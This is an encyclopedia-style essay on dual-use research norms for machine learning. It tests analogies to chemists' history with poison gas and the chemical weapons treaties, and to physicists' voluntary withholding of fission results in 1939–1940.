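# Dual-use research norms in machine learning and the precedents of the atomic bomb and chemical weapons

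## What the comparison claims and how to test it

Dual-use research norms are the expectations and rules for scientific work that could do harm as well as good. They cover whether scientists do such work, who supervises it, and how much of it they publish. Nuclear physics, chemistry and biology all have such norms. Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, has fewer, and its researchers disagree about how many it needs. Those who want more norms often cite the atomic bomb and chemical weapons, arguing that disaster taught physicists and chemists to think about what others might do with their results. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judged that the comparison to nuclear weapons had won out over at least fifty other analogies for artificial intelligence (AI).

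### Zunger's argument

Yonatan Zunger began his career as a physicist and later worked on security and privacy at Google. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook accounts and built psychological profiles to help its clients manipulate voters. Zunger responded with a Twitter thread and then, on 22 March, with a Boston Globe essay, *Computer science faces an ethics crisis. The Cambridge Analytica scandal proves it* (Zunger 2018). He wrote that computer science, unlike other sciences, had not yet faced serious consequences for its work. Chemistry had faced them with dynamite and the poison gas of the First World War, and physics with Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also cited eugenics in human biology, thalidomide and the Tuskegee syphilis study in medicine, and a series of collapsed bridges and dams in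 civil engineering. He urged computing to change before "its own Hiroshima".

The essay makes three claims: the older sciences learned restraint from catastrophe, computing has not, and computing should therefore borrow the institutions that the older sciences built. A reader could accept any of these and reject the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Zunger based the claim about catastrophe mostly on memory. As a graduate student he was close to two professors, one who told stories of the anti-war movement and one who talked obliquely about classified work on nuclear weapons. In the Twitter thread, which Memex's *Will computer science have an ethical reckoning?* preserves, he admitted that he knew the stories from chemistry less well. He did not claim that physicists get much formal teaching on the subject. The American Physical Society's *To Manage Future Risks of Emerging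 Technologies, Train Physicists in Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) supports him on this, citing an audience member at a panel who noted that most physicists in the United States get almost no ethics training. Zunger described a habit of talking about weapons, and said that people can talk about weapons for a whole career while they build them. The one change he reported in what physicists worked on was a drift away from military problems, which he dated to the years after the McCarthy hearings and the Vietnam War, well after the bomb.

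Examples in Zunger's own essay conflict with the claim that computing has had no lesson. He mentioned the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty programming killed three people, and IBM's role in the Holocaust. On his account these disasters changed little, which is evidence against the idea that catastrophe is enough to teach restraint. The weaker claim that computing and its neighbouring fields have few rules is better supported. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) contrasts robotics with the fields behind chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which have clear guidance, and in some cases regulation, on how to conduct and disseminate research. Robotics has little, and most engineers never study the subject at university.

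Zunger wanted computing to combine and adapt codes of ethics, the licensing of doctors and lawyers, the certification of senior engineers, and the review boards that screen experiments on people and animals. His best argument is that these would give engineers bargaining power. If breaking the rules ended a career, an employer could not easily replace an engineer who refused to break them. Quartz, which took up the essay as computing's "A-Bomb moment", pointed out that programmers are not a profession in the traditional sense and that many are self-taught, which makes rules from the top hard to apply. Review boards and licences also don't address what a stranger might do with a published result, which is the problem that the bomb and poison gas are supposed to illustrate. Review boards exist to protect the people and animals in experiments, and licences to protect clients from incompetence.

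### Vardi's two answers

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and a former editor of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, disputed the diagnosis in a January 2019 piece, *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* His example was the Ford Model T, which went into production in 1908. Car crashes now kill more than a million people a year, yet the fatality rate has fallen for a century because of safer cars, safer roads, driving licences and drunk-driving laws, not ethics training for drivers. He reasoned the same way about Facebook. Collecting personal data to sell targeted advertising was very profitable and, in many countries, entirely legal, so it was unreasonable to expect companies to give it up on ethical grounds. He concluded that computing had "a public policy crisis" and that the remedy was law.

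By the end of 2024, Vardi had partly changed his mind, though he still wanted regulation. In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, he wrote that his alarm at computing's effects on society had grown over five years of columns on corporate power, polarisation and business models he now called unethical. He had also come to believe that people who work for the big technology companies mostly do not ask themselves hard questions about these effects. His example was Uber, where he was sure that many employees knew the company was skirting regulations and dismissing safety problems, but stayed. A reader commented that it was unfair to blame individual workers, who have few options when their employer's demands conflict with their values.

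One company and a general impression are weak evidence about the conscience of a whole industry. Vardi's final position is still more plausible than his first, because a field can lack both good laws and good habits, and gaining one would not give it the other. Both men wrote mainly about products and business models, which limits how far their exchange applies to research. Although a government can order a company to change its product, nobody can recall a research method once other people have read it.

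### Terms

"Dual use" has two meanings, and arguments go wrong when people switch between them. In export law, it means having both civil and military uses. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, an official summary of European Union law, defines dual-use items this way and includes software. In most writing about research ethics, it means having both beneficial and harmful uses, as in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (2022), a study of how AI moves between civilian and defence research, describes a recent shift towards the second meaning.

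The military uses of a technology are not always the harmful ones. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, mention a brain scanner that assesses soldiers for damage from blasts, which is a military use and plainly a good one. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, discuss criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, which is a harmful use but not a military one. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that the label "dual-use" describes a technology but doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. That seems right, given how much of science and engineering the label covers.

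Biologists therefore needed a narrower category. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research that gets special review because someone could directly misapply its results to cause serious harm. The official American definition, in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), covers research that one can reasonably expect to yield such results "based on current understanding", which excludes remote possibilities. The policy that used this definition applied only to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. The United States replaced the latest version of its DURC rules in July 2026, according to the CITI Program, which publishes guidance on research compliance.

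A restraint norm is a shared expectation among researchers that some work should not be done, or should not be published in full. Prepublication review, which may be voluntary or compulsory, checks a manuscript for security risks before it is published. A field can have either without the other. Researchers may withhold results by custom without any review, and a government may review papers that researchers see nothing wrong with publishing.

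A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Typically, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Anyone who has the file of trained weights can run the model and alter it without paying for the training again. A chemistry paper on a synthesis contains no real equivalent of this file, because the reader still has to carry out the synthesis.

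### Points of control

Restricting research can mean quite different things, depending on when the restriction applies. There are six main points.

- Choice of topic. Scientists can leave a question alone, and funders can refuse to pay for it.
- Approval before work starts. A committee or agency examines the proposal and can require changes or stop it.
- Materials. Someone controls who may obtain pathogens, precursor chemicals, enriched uranium or, for machine learning, large amounts of computing hardware.
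- Publication. Authors, editors or governments delay a result, leave out details or withhold it altogether.
- Access. The result is public knowledge, but only some people may have the thing itself, such as a virus sample or a file of weights.
- Use. The law punishes misuse or makes it harder, whatever people know. Vardi's drunk-driving laws work here.

Most real systems combine several kinds of control. The United States Government's (2026) policy on high-risk life-science research, issued on 20 July, forbids federal funding for work that makes biological agents more dangerous. It requires applicants to state in writing whether their proposal might qualify, and it sends doubtful cases to an independent body, which should normally answer within 90 days. The safeguards it lists include advance disclosure to journals and limits on physical access to laboratories and materials. How much such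 a policy covers depends heavily on the stage at which control begins. Here, the review applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Designing a novel agent purely on a computer does not breach the policy unless a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved.

Different people are also involved at each point in the chain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a World Health Organization framework that shares responsibility among scientists, institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private organisations. Zunger's codes and review boards would apply mainly to the people who build things, while Vardi's example was mostly about cars, roads and drivers, so Zunger and Vardi could both be right about their own part of the chain.

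### Five questions

A precedent is relevant to machine learning only if the conditions that made restraint possible or useful also exist in that field. Five questions help identify those conditions.

1. Who imposed the restraint?
2. What did they restrict?
3. How much of what a misuser needs does published knowledge supply?
4. How soon would others find the same result?
5. Is there a defence that publication helps?

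It matters whether scientists adopted a restraint as a norm or a state ordered it. Mint's opinion piece *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (2026) argues that the American government started the bomb project, oversaw it and controlled the technology afterwards, while AI has no such overseer. If governments did most of the restricting, the history of physics is weak evidence for what researchers will do on their own. It also matters what was restricted. A ban on using a weapon doesn't stop anyone from publishing the science behind it, so it would be wrong to cite such a ban as a precedent for withholding papers.

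The remaining questions come from Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for estimating whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders, which they call the offence-defence balance of knowledge. The balance depends partly on sufficiency, meaning how close the publication comes to containing everything an attacker needs. Sufficiency is high for a software flaw published with working attack code, which a near-beginner can use, and low for a finding that demands heavy investment and further expertise. The type of material released matters here as much as the topic. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a scientific insight helps highly skilled readers most, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help those who could not afford the training.

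The speed of rediscovery matters because secrecy achieves little against someone who would soon have found the result anyway. Publication most helps people who can apply a result but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against reasoning that an author may as well publish because another group is about to. They want authors to ask instead what decision the whole field should adopt. This is good advice for people setting a norm, but it is less persuasive for a lone author, who cannot bind a rival and whose silence achieves little if that rival publishes next month.

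Publication helps defence much more in some fields than in others. Software makers can often write a fix for a flaw within weeks and send it out automatically, so publishing the flaw after warning the maker tends to improve security. In 2003 a computer security researcher applied the same custom to locks by publishing a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Their criticism had some merit, because the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key systems building by building.

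Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would damage security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from general features of the two fields, without measurements of misuse. They also considered only the security effects of openness, leaving out benefits such as faster science and outside scrutiny of laboratories. A poor result on their framework is therefore a reason for caution but does not settle whether to publish.

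An analogy can hold on one of these questions and fail on another. Consider the claim that releasing the weights of a voice-cloning model is like publishing designs for uranium centrifuges in the 1960s. The likeness is fairly good on defence. A centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone protect themselves from nuclear weapons, and a voice-cloning model does little for the people it might deceive, who recognise one another by voice and cannot easily replace that habit. Software that detects cloned speech might help, but it could require monitoring calls and would sometimes flag real ones. The likeness fails on sufficiency. A government with the blueprint still has to build the centrifuges and obtain uranium, and the *International AI Safety Report* rates the risk of AI spreading nuclear weapons as lower than the chemical and biological risk chiefly because the materials are so hard to get.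 A fraudster with the weights needs only a computer, a recording of the victim's boss and a telephone. The centrifuge comparison is therefore a fair reason to doubt that release would help defenders, but it should not lead anyone to expect a shortage of materials to slow attackers.

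## Chemists and chemical weapons, 1915–2015

Chemistry offers an early test of Zunger's claim that catastrophe teaches scientists restraint, because chemists proposed, made and helped to deliver the poison gas of the First World War. They did so even though the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had already outlawed asphyxiating gases and poisoned weapons, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a treaty history from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

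### Haber and Immerwahr

By late 1914 trench warfare on the Western Front had reached a stalemate, and the German army's first experiments with irritant chemicals had failed. Fritz Haber, who directed a chemistry institute in Berlin and had worked out how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, proposed using chlorine instead, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. On 22 April 1915 German troops released about 150 tonnes of it near Ypres in Belgium. About 1,000 people died, according to early reports. By the end of the war, gas had caused more than 100,000 deaths and over a million casualties, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

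Many senior German officers disliked poison gas at first. The scientists seem to have had fewer scruples. Haber's institute switched to military work without noticeable resistance, and by 1917 it employed about 1,500 people. James Franck, Gustav Hertz and Otto Hahn, all future Nobel laureates, served in the gas units at the front. A few chemists objected, including Hermann Staudinger, a German working in Zurich, who criticised gas warfare in print. Haber responded angrily to Staudinger and never renounced his own views.

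Popular accounts often present Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, who had a doctorate in chemistry, as chemistry's conscience. She killed herself on the night of 1 May 1915, after a party at their house to celebrate the gas attack at Ypres. Science in School's *Experiments in integrity*, an article on the ethics of chemistry, states as fact that she killed herself in protest at Haber's work.

Historians cannot establish that Clara Immerwahr killed herself because of her husband Fritz Haber's work on chemical weapons. Friedrich and Hoffmann note in *Clara Immerwahr* that no farewell letter survives and that nearly all the testimony comes from interviews in the 1950s and 1960s. The witnesses contradict one another. James Franck thought that chemical warfare had surely played a part, and a cousin recalled that Immerwahr had described the gruesome effects of gas on test animals shortly before her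 death. A relative by marriage called the stories of her pleading with Haber nonsense. The institute's mechanic said that she was proud of her husband's war service and that she had found him with another woman on the night of her death. Her supposed description of gas as a perversion of science goes back to a 1967 book that gives no source.

Edith Hahn and the physicist Lise Meitner both wrote about Immerwahr's death within days and attributed it to an unhappy marriage. Their letters deserve more weight than memories collected forty years later. Still, Hahn was writing to her husband Otto, who was serving with the gas troops, so her silence about gas is weak evidence that Immerwahr didn't mind it. Friedrich and Hoffmann conclude that several causes probably combined, including the deaths of close friends and the war itself, with gas making things worse. Even if her death was a protest, it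 was one person's protest and did not change what the institute did next.

### The Geneva Protocol and the American chemists

On 17 June 1925, governments meeting in Geneva signed a one-page protocol against the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. States could still research, make and stockpile gas. Zanders explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that they bound themselves only towards one another, so a country attacked with gas could reply in kind. Many governments explicitly reserved that right when they ratified, which made the Protocol in effect a ban on first use.

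In 1920 a commission of military officers advising the League of Nations decided that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. A year later Lord Robert Cecil, an architect of the League and a leading opponent of gas warfare, proposed an appeal to scientists to publish all their research on war gases. He reasoned that no country would gain much from a weapon that every other country understood. His proposal complicates the use of chemistry as a precedent for withholding research results.

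The American Chemical Society met in Los Angeles that August. Its council adopted a resolution against the Protocol on 3 August 1925, according to a later letter from the Society's president, Alan Nixon (1973). The Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925), a short report cabled from New York, described more than a thousand members condemning the ban as a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States. They gave three reasons:

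- Gas was humane, and giving it up meant going back to "the old butchery of attack".
- Pacifists were trying to undermine national defence.
- Ratification would get in the way of scientific research for defence.

The first reason had some statistical support. According to British army figures, which historians now dispute, only about 3 per cent of gas casualties died, a far lower share than among men hit by other weapons. Doctors at the time knew little about the lasting damage. The third reason was legally wrong, because the Protocol did not restrict research, but it was probably right about funding. Supporters of gas warfare argued that Congress would be reluctant to pay for a weapon that the country had promised not to use first.

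That mattered a great deal to the Chemical Warfare Service, the branch of the US Army that developed poison gas. By the armistice, its arsenal at Edgewood, Maryland, was making 30 tons of mustard gas a day. After the war the Service was at risk of being closed, and its chief, General Amos Fries, spent the 1920s building support for it in industry and Congress. He already had many supporters in the Society, where at least 500 members had worked for the Service during the war.

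In 1922 the Senate had approved a similar ban by 72 votes to none, seven weeks after the signing, but that treaty never took effect because France objected to another part of it. The Senate did not debate the Geneva Protocol until almost 18 months after it was signed. In the meantime the American Chemical Society lobbied every senator, arguing that, judging by history, any effective weapon would be used. A dozen veterans' organisations also lobbied against the Protocol. The State Department withdrew it in December 1926 without a vote.

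NTI attributes the treaty's defeat to lobbying by the Service and the chemical industry. Chemists were not solely to blame, because the administration let the matter drift and failed to enlist the War and Navy Departments, which were inclined to support the treaty. But seven years after the war, the largest chemical society in the country was campaigning against the treaty. The experience of making gas seems to have been part of the reason, since it had given American chemists money, standing and colleagues in the military.

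### The reversal

The Society held its position for 45 years and changed it only after the government had acted. In 1966 Hungary accused the United States at the United Nations of breaching the Protocol in Vietnam, where American forces were using tear gas and herbicides. President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that he would resubmit the Protocol to the Senate, and did so in August 1970. The Society's board endorsed ratification on 13 September and its council on 15 September.

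The Society gave little explanation for its reversal. According to the text that Alan Nixon quoted to the Senate, the board and council had "thoroughly considered" the Protocol and the President's request, supported that request, and now replaced the contrary resolution of 1925. They did not say whether gas had in fact been humane. In a letter to President Ford, the Society added only that it had changed its mind after years of serious study. Price (1974) enclosed a copy of that letter when he lobbied another senator.

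Richard Nixon's administration maintained that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, so that American forces could go on using both. The Society's public affairs committee asked whether the 1970 resolution had gone far enough, and in June 1973 the board voted, with one dissent, to call for ratification without that exemption. The council agreed in August. The Society was now opposing the government on a current military question, when about 70 per cent of its members worked in industry.

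Charles Price, a former president of the Society, gave the fullest reasons in the American Chemical Society (1974) letter of 11 December, which he described as his personal view in support of the official position. He noted that the administration had by then agreed to give up nearly all the ways it had used these chemicals in Vietnam. The exemption therefore had almost no military value left, but it could seriously weaken the treaty. Price suspected that it was meant to protect the officers who had authorised those uses, and he thought it would be tragic to damage a lasting treaty for such a temporary concern.

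Arms-control campaigners helped bring this about. Price also chaired the Council for a Livable World, which lobbied for disarmament. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson urged the Society to write directly to the President and the Secretary of State. Friedman (1974), replying as the Society's president, told him that its officers and directors almost unanimously supported the new position. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously that December. The administration renounced most first use of herbicides and tear gas in war, which gave the chemists much of what they wanted in practice, but it never gave up its interpretation of the Protocol's text.

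Chemical companies took longer, and in the 1960s they were still lobbying against the Protocol. Lawsuits over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, then cost Monsanto alone about $83 million, and in 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for new nerve-gas shells. By then the industry's trade association was helping diplomats write a much stronger treaty, even though it would bring inspectors into its members' plants. Concern for reputation explains this change better than Ypres does, because the industry changed its position 70 years after Ypres but within a few years of scandals involving its own companies.

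### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997, closing the gaps that the Protocol had left. Members promise never to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons under any circumstances, including in retaliation. They must also destroy the weapons they have, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes.

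A ban on chemical weapons is hard to write because industry needs many poisonous chemicals, so the drafters defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any precursor that can be used to make one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but banned in a bomb. The definition also covers poisons that have not yet been invented.

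Inspectors cannot check intentions everywhere, so the Convention adds three lists, called schedules, to tell them where to look.

| Schedule | What it contains | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with little or no use except as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and some of their closest precursors | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
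| 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with modest commercial uses | Plants above set quantities declare their activities and accept inspection |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year declare it, and the larger ones accept inspection |

Governments collect declarations from companies and pass them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors visit plants to check that the equipment and records match the declarations. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. No member did so in the Convention's first 25 years. Each member must also make the banned activities crimes under its own law, so that the bans apply to individuals as well as states.

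The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban extends to chemicals not listed in its schedules, including chlorine when it is used as a weapon. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up a declared stockpile of 1,300 tonnes. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to drop chlorine despite the ban.

Controls apply extensively to chemical manufacturing but hardly at all to chemical journals. A university laboratory may even make under 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical a year for research without an international declaration. No one has to submit a manuscript to the OPCW, and the Convention commits its members to allow the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. It forbids anyone to assist a weapons programme, so a chemist who coached a bomb-maker would break the law, but one who published an ordinary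 paper on a toxic compound would not. Governments that have kept chemistry secret have generally done so to protect their own weapons. In the 1930s, for example, German industrial chemists discovered the first nerve agents while looking for insecticides, and the army classified the work.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The risk of publishing chemistry research freely depends largely on how much the papers help someone who wants to kill. The best-known evidence comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult that recruited people with graduate training in science. In the early 1990s it set out to make sarin, a nerve agent that chemists had described in print decades earlier, and built a factory meant to produce about 70 tonnes.

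Aum's factory never worked as planned. Leaks injured cult members and led neighbours to complain, and Aum made only small batches of sarin, far less than it had intended. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people; an eighth victim died years later. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with impure sarin, using a crude method of release. That attack killed 13 people, by the usual count, and sent more than 5,000 to hospital. Aum also tried to use biological weapons, but those attempts killed nobody.

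Aum lacked, among other things, tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and that a written account doesn't convey. Money could not quickly make up for it. Published chemistry was enough for the cult to commit murder but did not get it close to the mass killing it intended, which supports a moderate view of how much the literature reveals.

The case is weaker evidence than it may seem. Aum had destroyed much of its material early in 1995 because it feared discovery, and it prepared the subway attack in a hurry, expecting a police raid. A more patient group might have done much more harm, and a single case is not enough to estimate how often other groups would fail.

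### The Hague Ethical Guidelines

In 2015, a century after the gas attack at Ypres, chemists from more than 20 countries met under OPCW auspices and wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines. The guidelines are voluntary, and chemical societies, universities and companies can build them into their own codes. The central principle is that people should use chemistry to benefit humankind and protect the environment.

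They ask several concrete things of chemists:

- Know that chemicals have multiple uses, including as weapons, and know the laws that apply.
- Teach this to students and colleagues.
- Protect chemicals, equipment and facilities against theft and diversion.
- Report misuse, including misuse of scientific knowledge, to the authorities.
- If they supervise others, make sure that those people do not put the laboratory to harmful use.

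The Guidelines also tell chemists to promote the exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes. They do not tell them to withhold a dangerous result or send it for review. They say that misuse is wrong, but give little help to a chemist who discovers an unusually simple way to make a poison and must decide what to publish.

The Hague Ethical Guidelines also carry no penalties. Their value lies mostly in teaching. Chemists wrote them in 2015, 18 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention had made the main prohibitions law, which suggests how much the profession had needed that teaching. AI researchers who called for a ban on autonomous weapons the same year could fairly cite chemists' broad support for such treaties, although that support had come late.

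### Chemistry and the five questions

Governments imposed the restraint by negotiating the Protocol and the Convention and writing the criminal laws that followed. American chemists at first opposed the Protocol, then backed it a month after the President asked the Senate to ratify it. In 1973 they pressed for more than the government wanted. This shows that a professional body can strengthen a rule once the state has adopted it, but chemistry offers little evidence that such a body will start one.

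Governments restricted the use of chemical weapons from 1925, and later their possession and production and the movement of precursors. They mostly did not restrict research topics or journals, so chemistry is a better model for rules about who may hold a dangerous product than for limits on what machine learning researchers publish.

Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that published knowledge supplies a substantial part of what is needed to make chemical weapons, but well short of all of it. In a 2022 demonstration, researchers used a drug-discovery model to propose thousands of toxic molecules but did not make any. The remaining work needs materials that sellers can refuse to supply and plants that inspectors can visit, so controls on production can work even while the knowledge stays public.

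States with a chemical industry quickly rediscovered one another's methods. Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, and by March 1918 an American team under James Conant had an efficient way to make it. A British group at Cambridge had one at about the same time. Keeping such research out of journals would have delayed a major power by a few months at most. It might have hindered a group like Aum more, because its members could follow published work but had shown no ability to invent a nerve agent themselves.

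Shared knowledge helps defence against gas, but unevenly. A mask filter has to suit the gas, so its designers must know what the enemy is using. By the end of January 1916 Germany had equipped its whole Western Front with masks, and chemists on both sides then looked for compounds that would get through them. Civilians on a train have no masks, so they depend on doctors. Openness helped doctors during the Tokyo attack. That morning, a physician who had treated the Matsumoto victims recognised the symptoms from the television news and told hospitals in the capital what he had learned.

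## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1933–1979

Chemists left most restrictions on their research to governments, but physicists briefly imposed their own. In 1940, five years before the bombing of Hiroshima, nuclear physicists in the United States voluntarily stopped publishing their most important results because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

### Szilard's proposal

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart (1976) reconstructed the campaign from private papers and interviews. It began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled Nazi persecution to England in 1933. Szilard realised that if a particle striking an atom could knock out two more particles, each of those might strike another atom, setting off a chain reaction that released enormous energy. He patented the idea because a patent was the only way a scientist could then control how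 others used his work, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

In 1935 Szilard proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share any results in the dangerous area only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought secrecy was alien to science, and they suspected that Szilard wanted his patents for money. They also thought that his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Szilard had predicted that people would think any action premature until it was too late, but a publication ban in 1935 would have covered a good deal of harmless physics to guard against a reaction that nobody knew how to produce.

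That changed in January 1939, when physicists learned that a neutron, an uncharged particle from the atomic nucleus, can split a uranium atom in two. Otto Hahn, who had served in Haber's gas units, helped discover this process, called fission. Szilard was by then in New York, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi, a recent refugee from Fascist Italy. When Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He doubted that a splitting atom would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

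In *Nuclear Fission*, a study of reactions to the discovery, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939 but prompted little moral reflection among nuclear physicists. They assumed that if anyone built such a weapon, it would be the next generation.

### The telegrams of 1939

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was one of the few that could find out whether fission releases neutrons. He said that some physicists in New York were worried about bombs and that he would cable if they agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. The French heard no more for weeks, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

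Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University had just found the same thing. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication.

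When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released by each fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. They left it to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, to decide whether to publish, and he took some time to do so.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, telegraphed a detailed plan to his friend Hans Halban in Joliot's group. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to the plan, although he doubted both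 that a bomb was feasible and that the secret could be kept.

Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from the Washington group. This was a misunderstanding, since the group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard promptly explained this, but Joliot answered that he had studied the question and wanted to publish.

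The French had other reasons too. They thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and they needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for it. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting, and they expected copies of any private papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. They might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Pegram now decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group released its papers.

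On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. The German warnings led to a research group called the Uranium Club, but Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* notes that the group had little government support at first and lost many of its physicists to the army. Weart's judgment that Szilard's plan had come "within an inch of success" seems generous, because even with Joliot's agreement, capable physicists in Berlin and Leningrad were never going to join the pact.

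### Breit's committee

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once the war began in September 1939. In the United States, Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to organise secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra, because they needed publications to make their names. The committee did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral who sat in on a meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

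By then physicists had started to withhold their work, one paper at a time. Szilard withheld his calculations on nuclear reactors, and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, held back a thesis that was already in proof. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep a measurement on carbon secret, but gave in when Pegram asked. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Szilard told Turner that his own reactor paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner withheld his paper too.

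Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on the first step of the process that Turner had described. They had not seen how their work related to fission. Their mistake is a strong argument for outside review, since authors can't withhold a result for being dangerous if they don't know that it is.

Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had already found a way to prevent a repetition. He had spoken up for censorship at the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and now chaired its subcommittee on uranium. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes the procedure:

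- An editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent it to Breit, directly or through the main committee.
- Breit usually circulated it to the subcommittee's other members, who included Pegram, Eugene Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey.
- He then told the editor whether to print it.

Authors whose papers Breit stopped could expect them to be published eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the system covered nearly all American research on fission. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the system six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

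This prepublication review was voluntary. Weart writes that physicists ran it with no government participation. That is nearly right, but one member of the subcommittee, Lyman Briggs, directed a federal bureau and chaired the government's uranium committee. The system had unusual advantages, since few laboratories could do the work, one journal handled most of the important papers, and the reviewers knew the authors. The need for review also soon shrank because, according to the Smyth Report, so many physicists joined secret war projects that hardly any papers were left to review.

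### What they published and what they withheld

Making a bomb required many findings rather than a single secret, and about half of the important ones were already in print when Breit's committee started work.

| Finding | Date | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Published |
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Published |
| Each fission releases two or more neutrons on average | March–April 1939 | Published, after a short delay at Columbia |
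| A rare form of uranium, uranium-235, is the one that fissions readily | 1939 | Published |
| A reactor should work if a suitable material can slow the neutrons | 1939–1940 | Withheld by several groups |
| Carbon is suitable for slowing neutrons | Spring 1940 | Withheld |
| A reactor can produce plutonium | May 1940 | Withheld |
| Uranium turns into neptunium, the step before plutonium | June 1940 | Published |
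| A bomb needs kilograms of uranium-235, not tons | Spring 1940 | Withheld, in a secret British memorandum |
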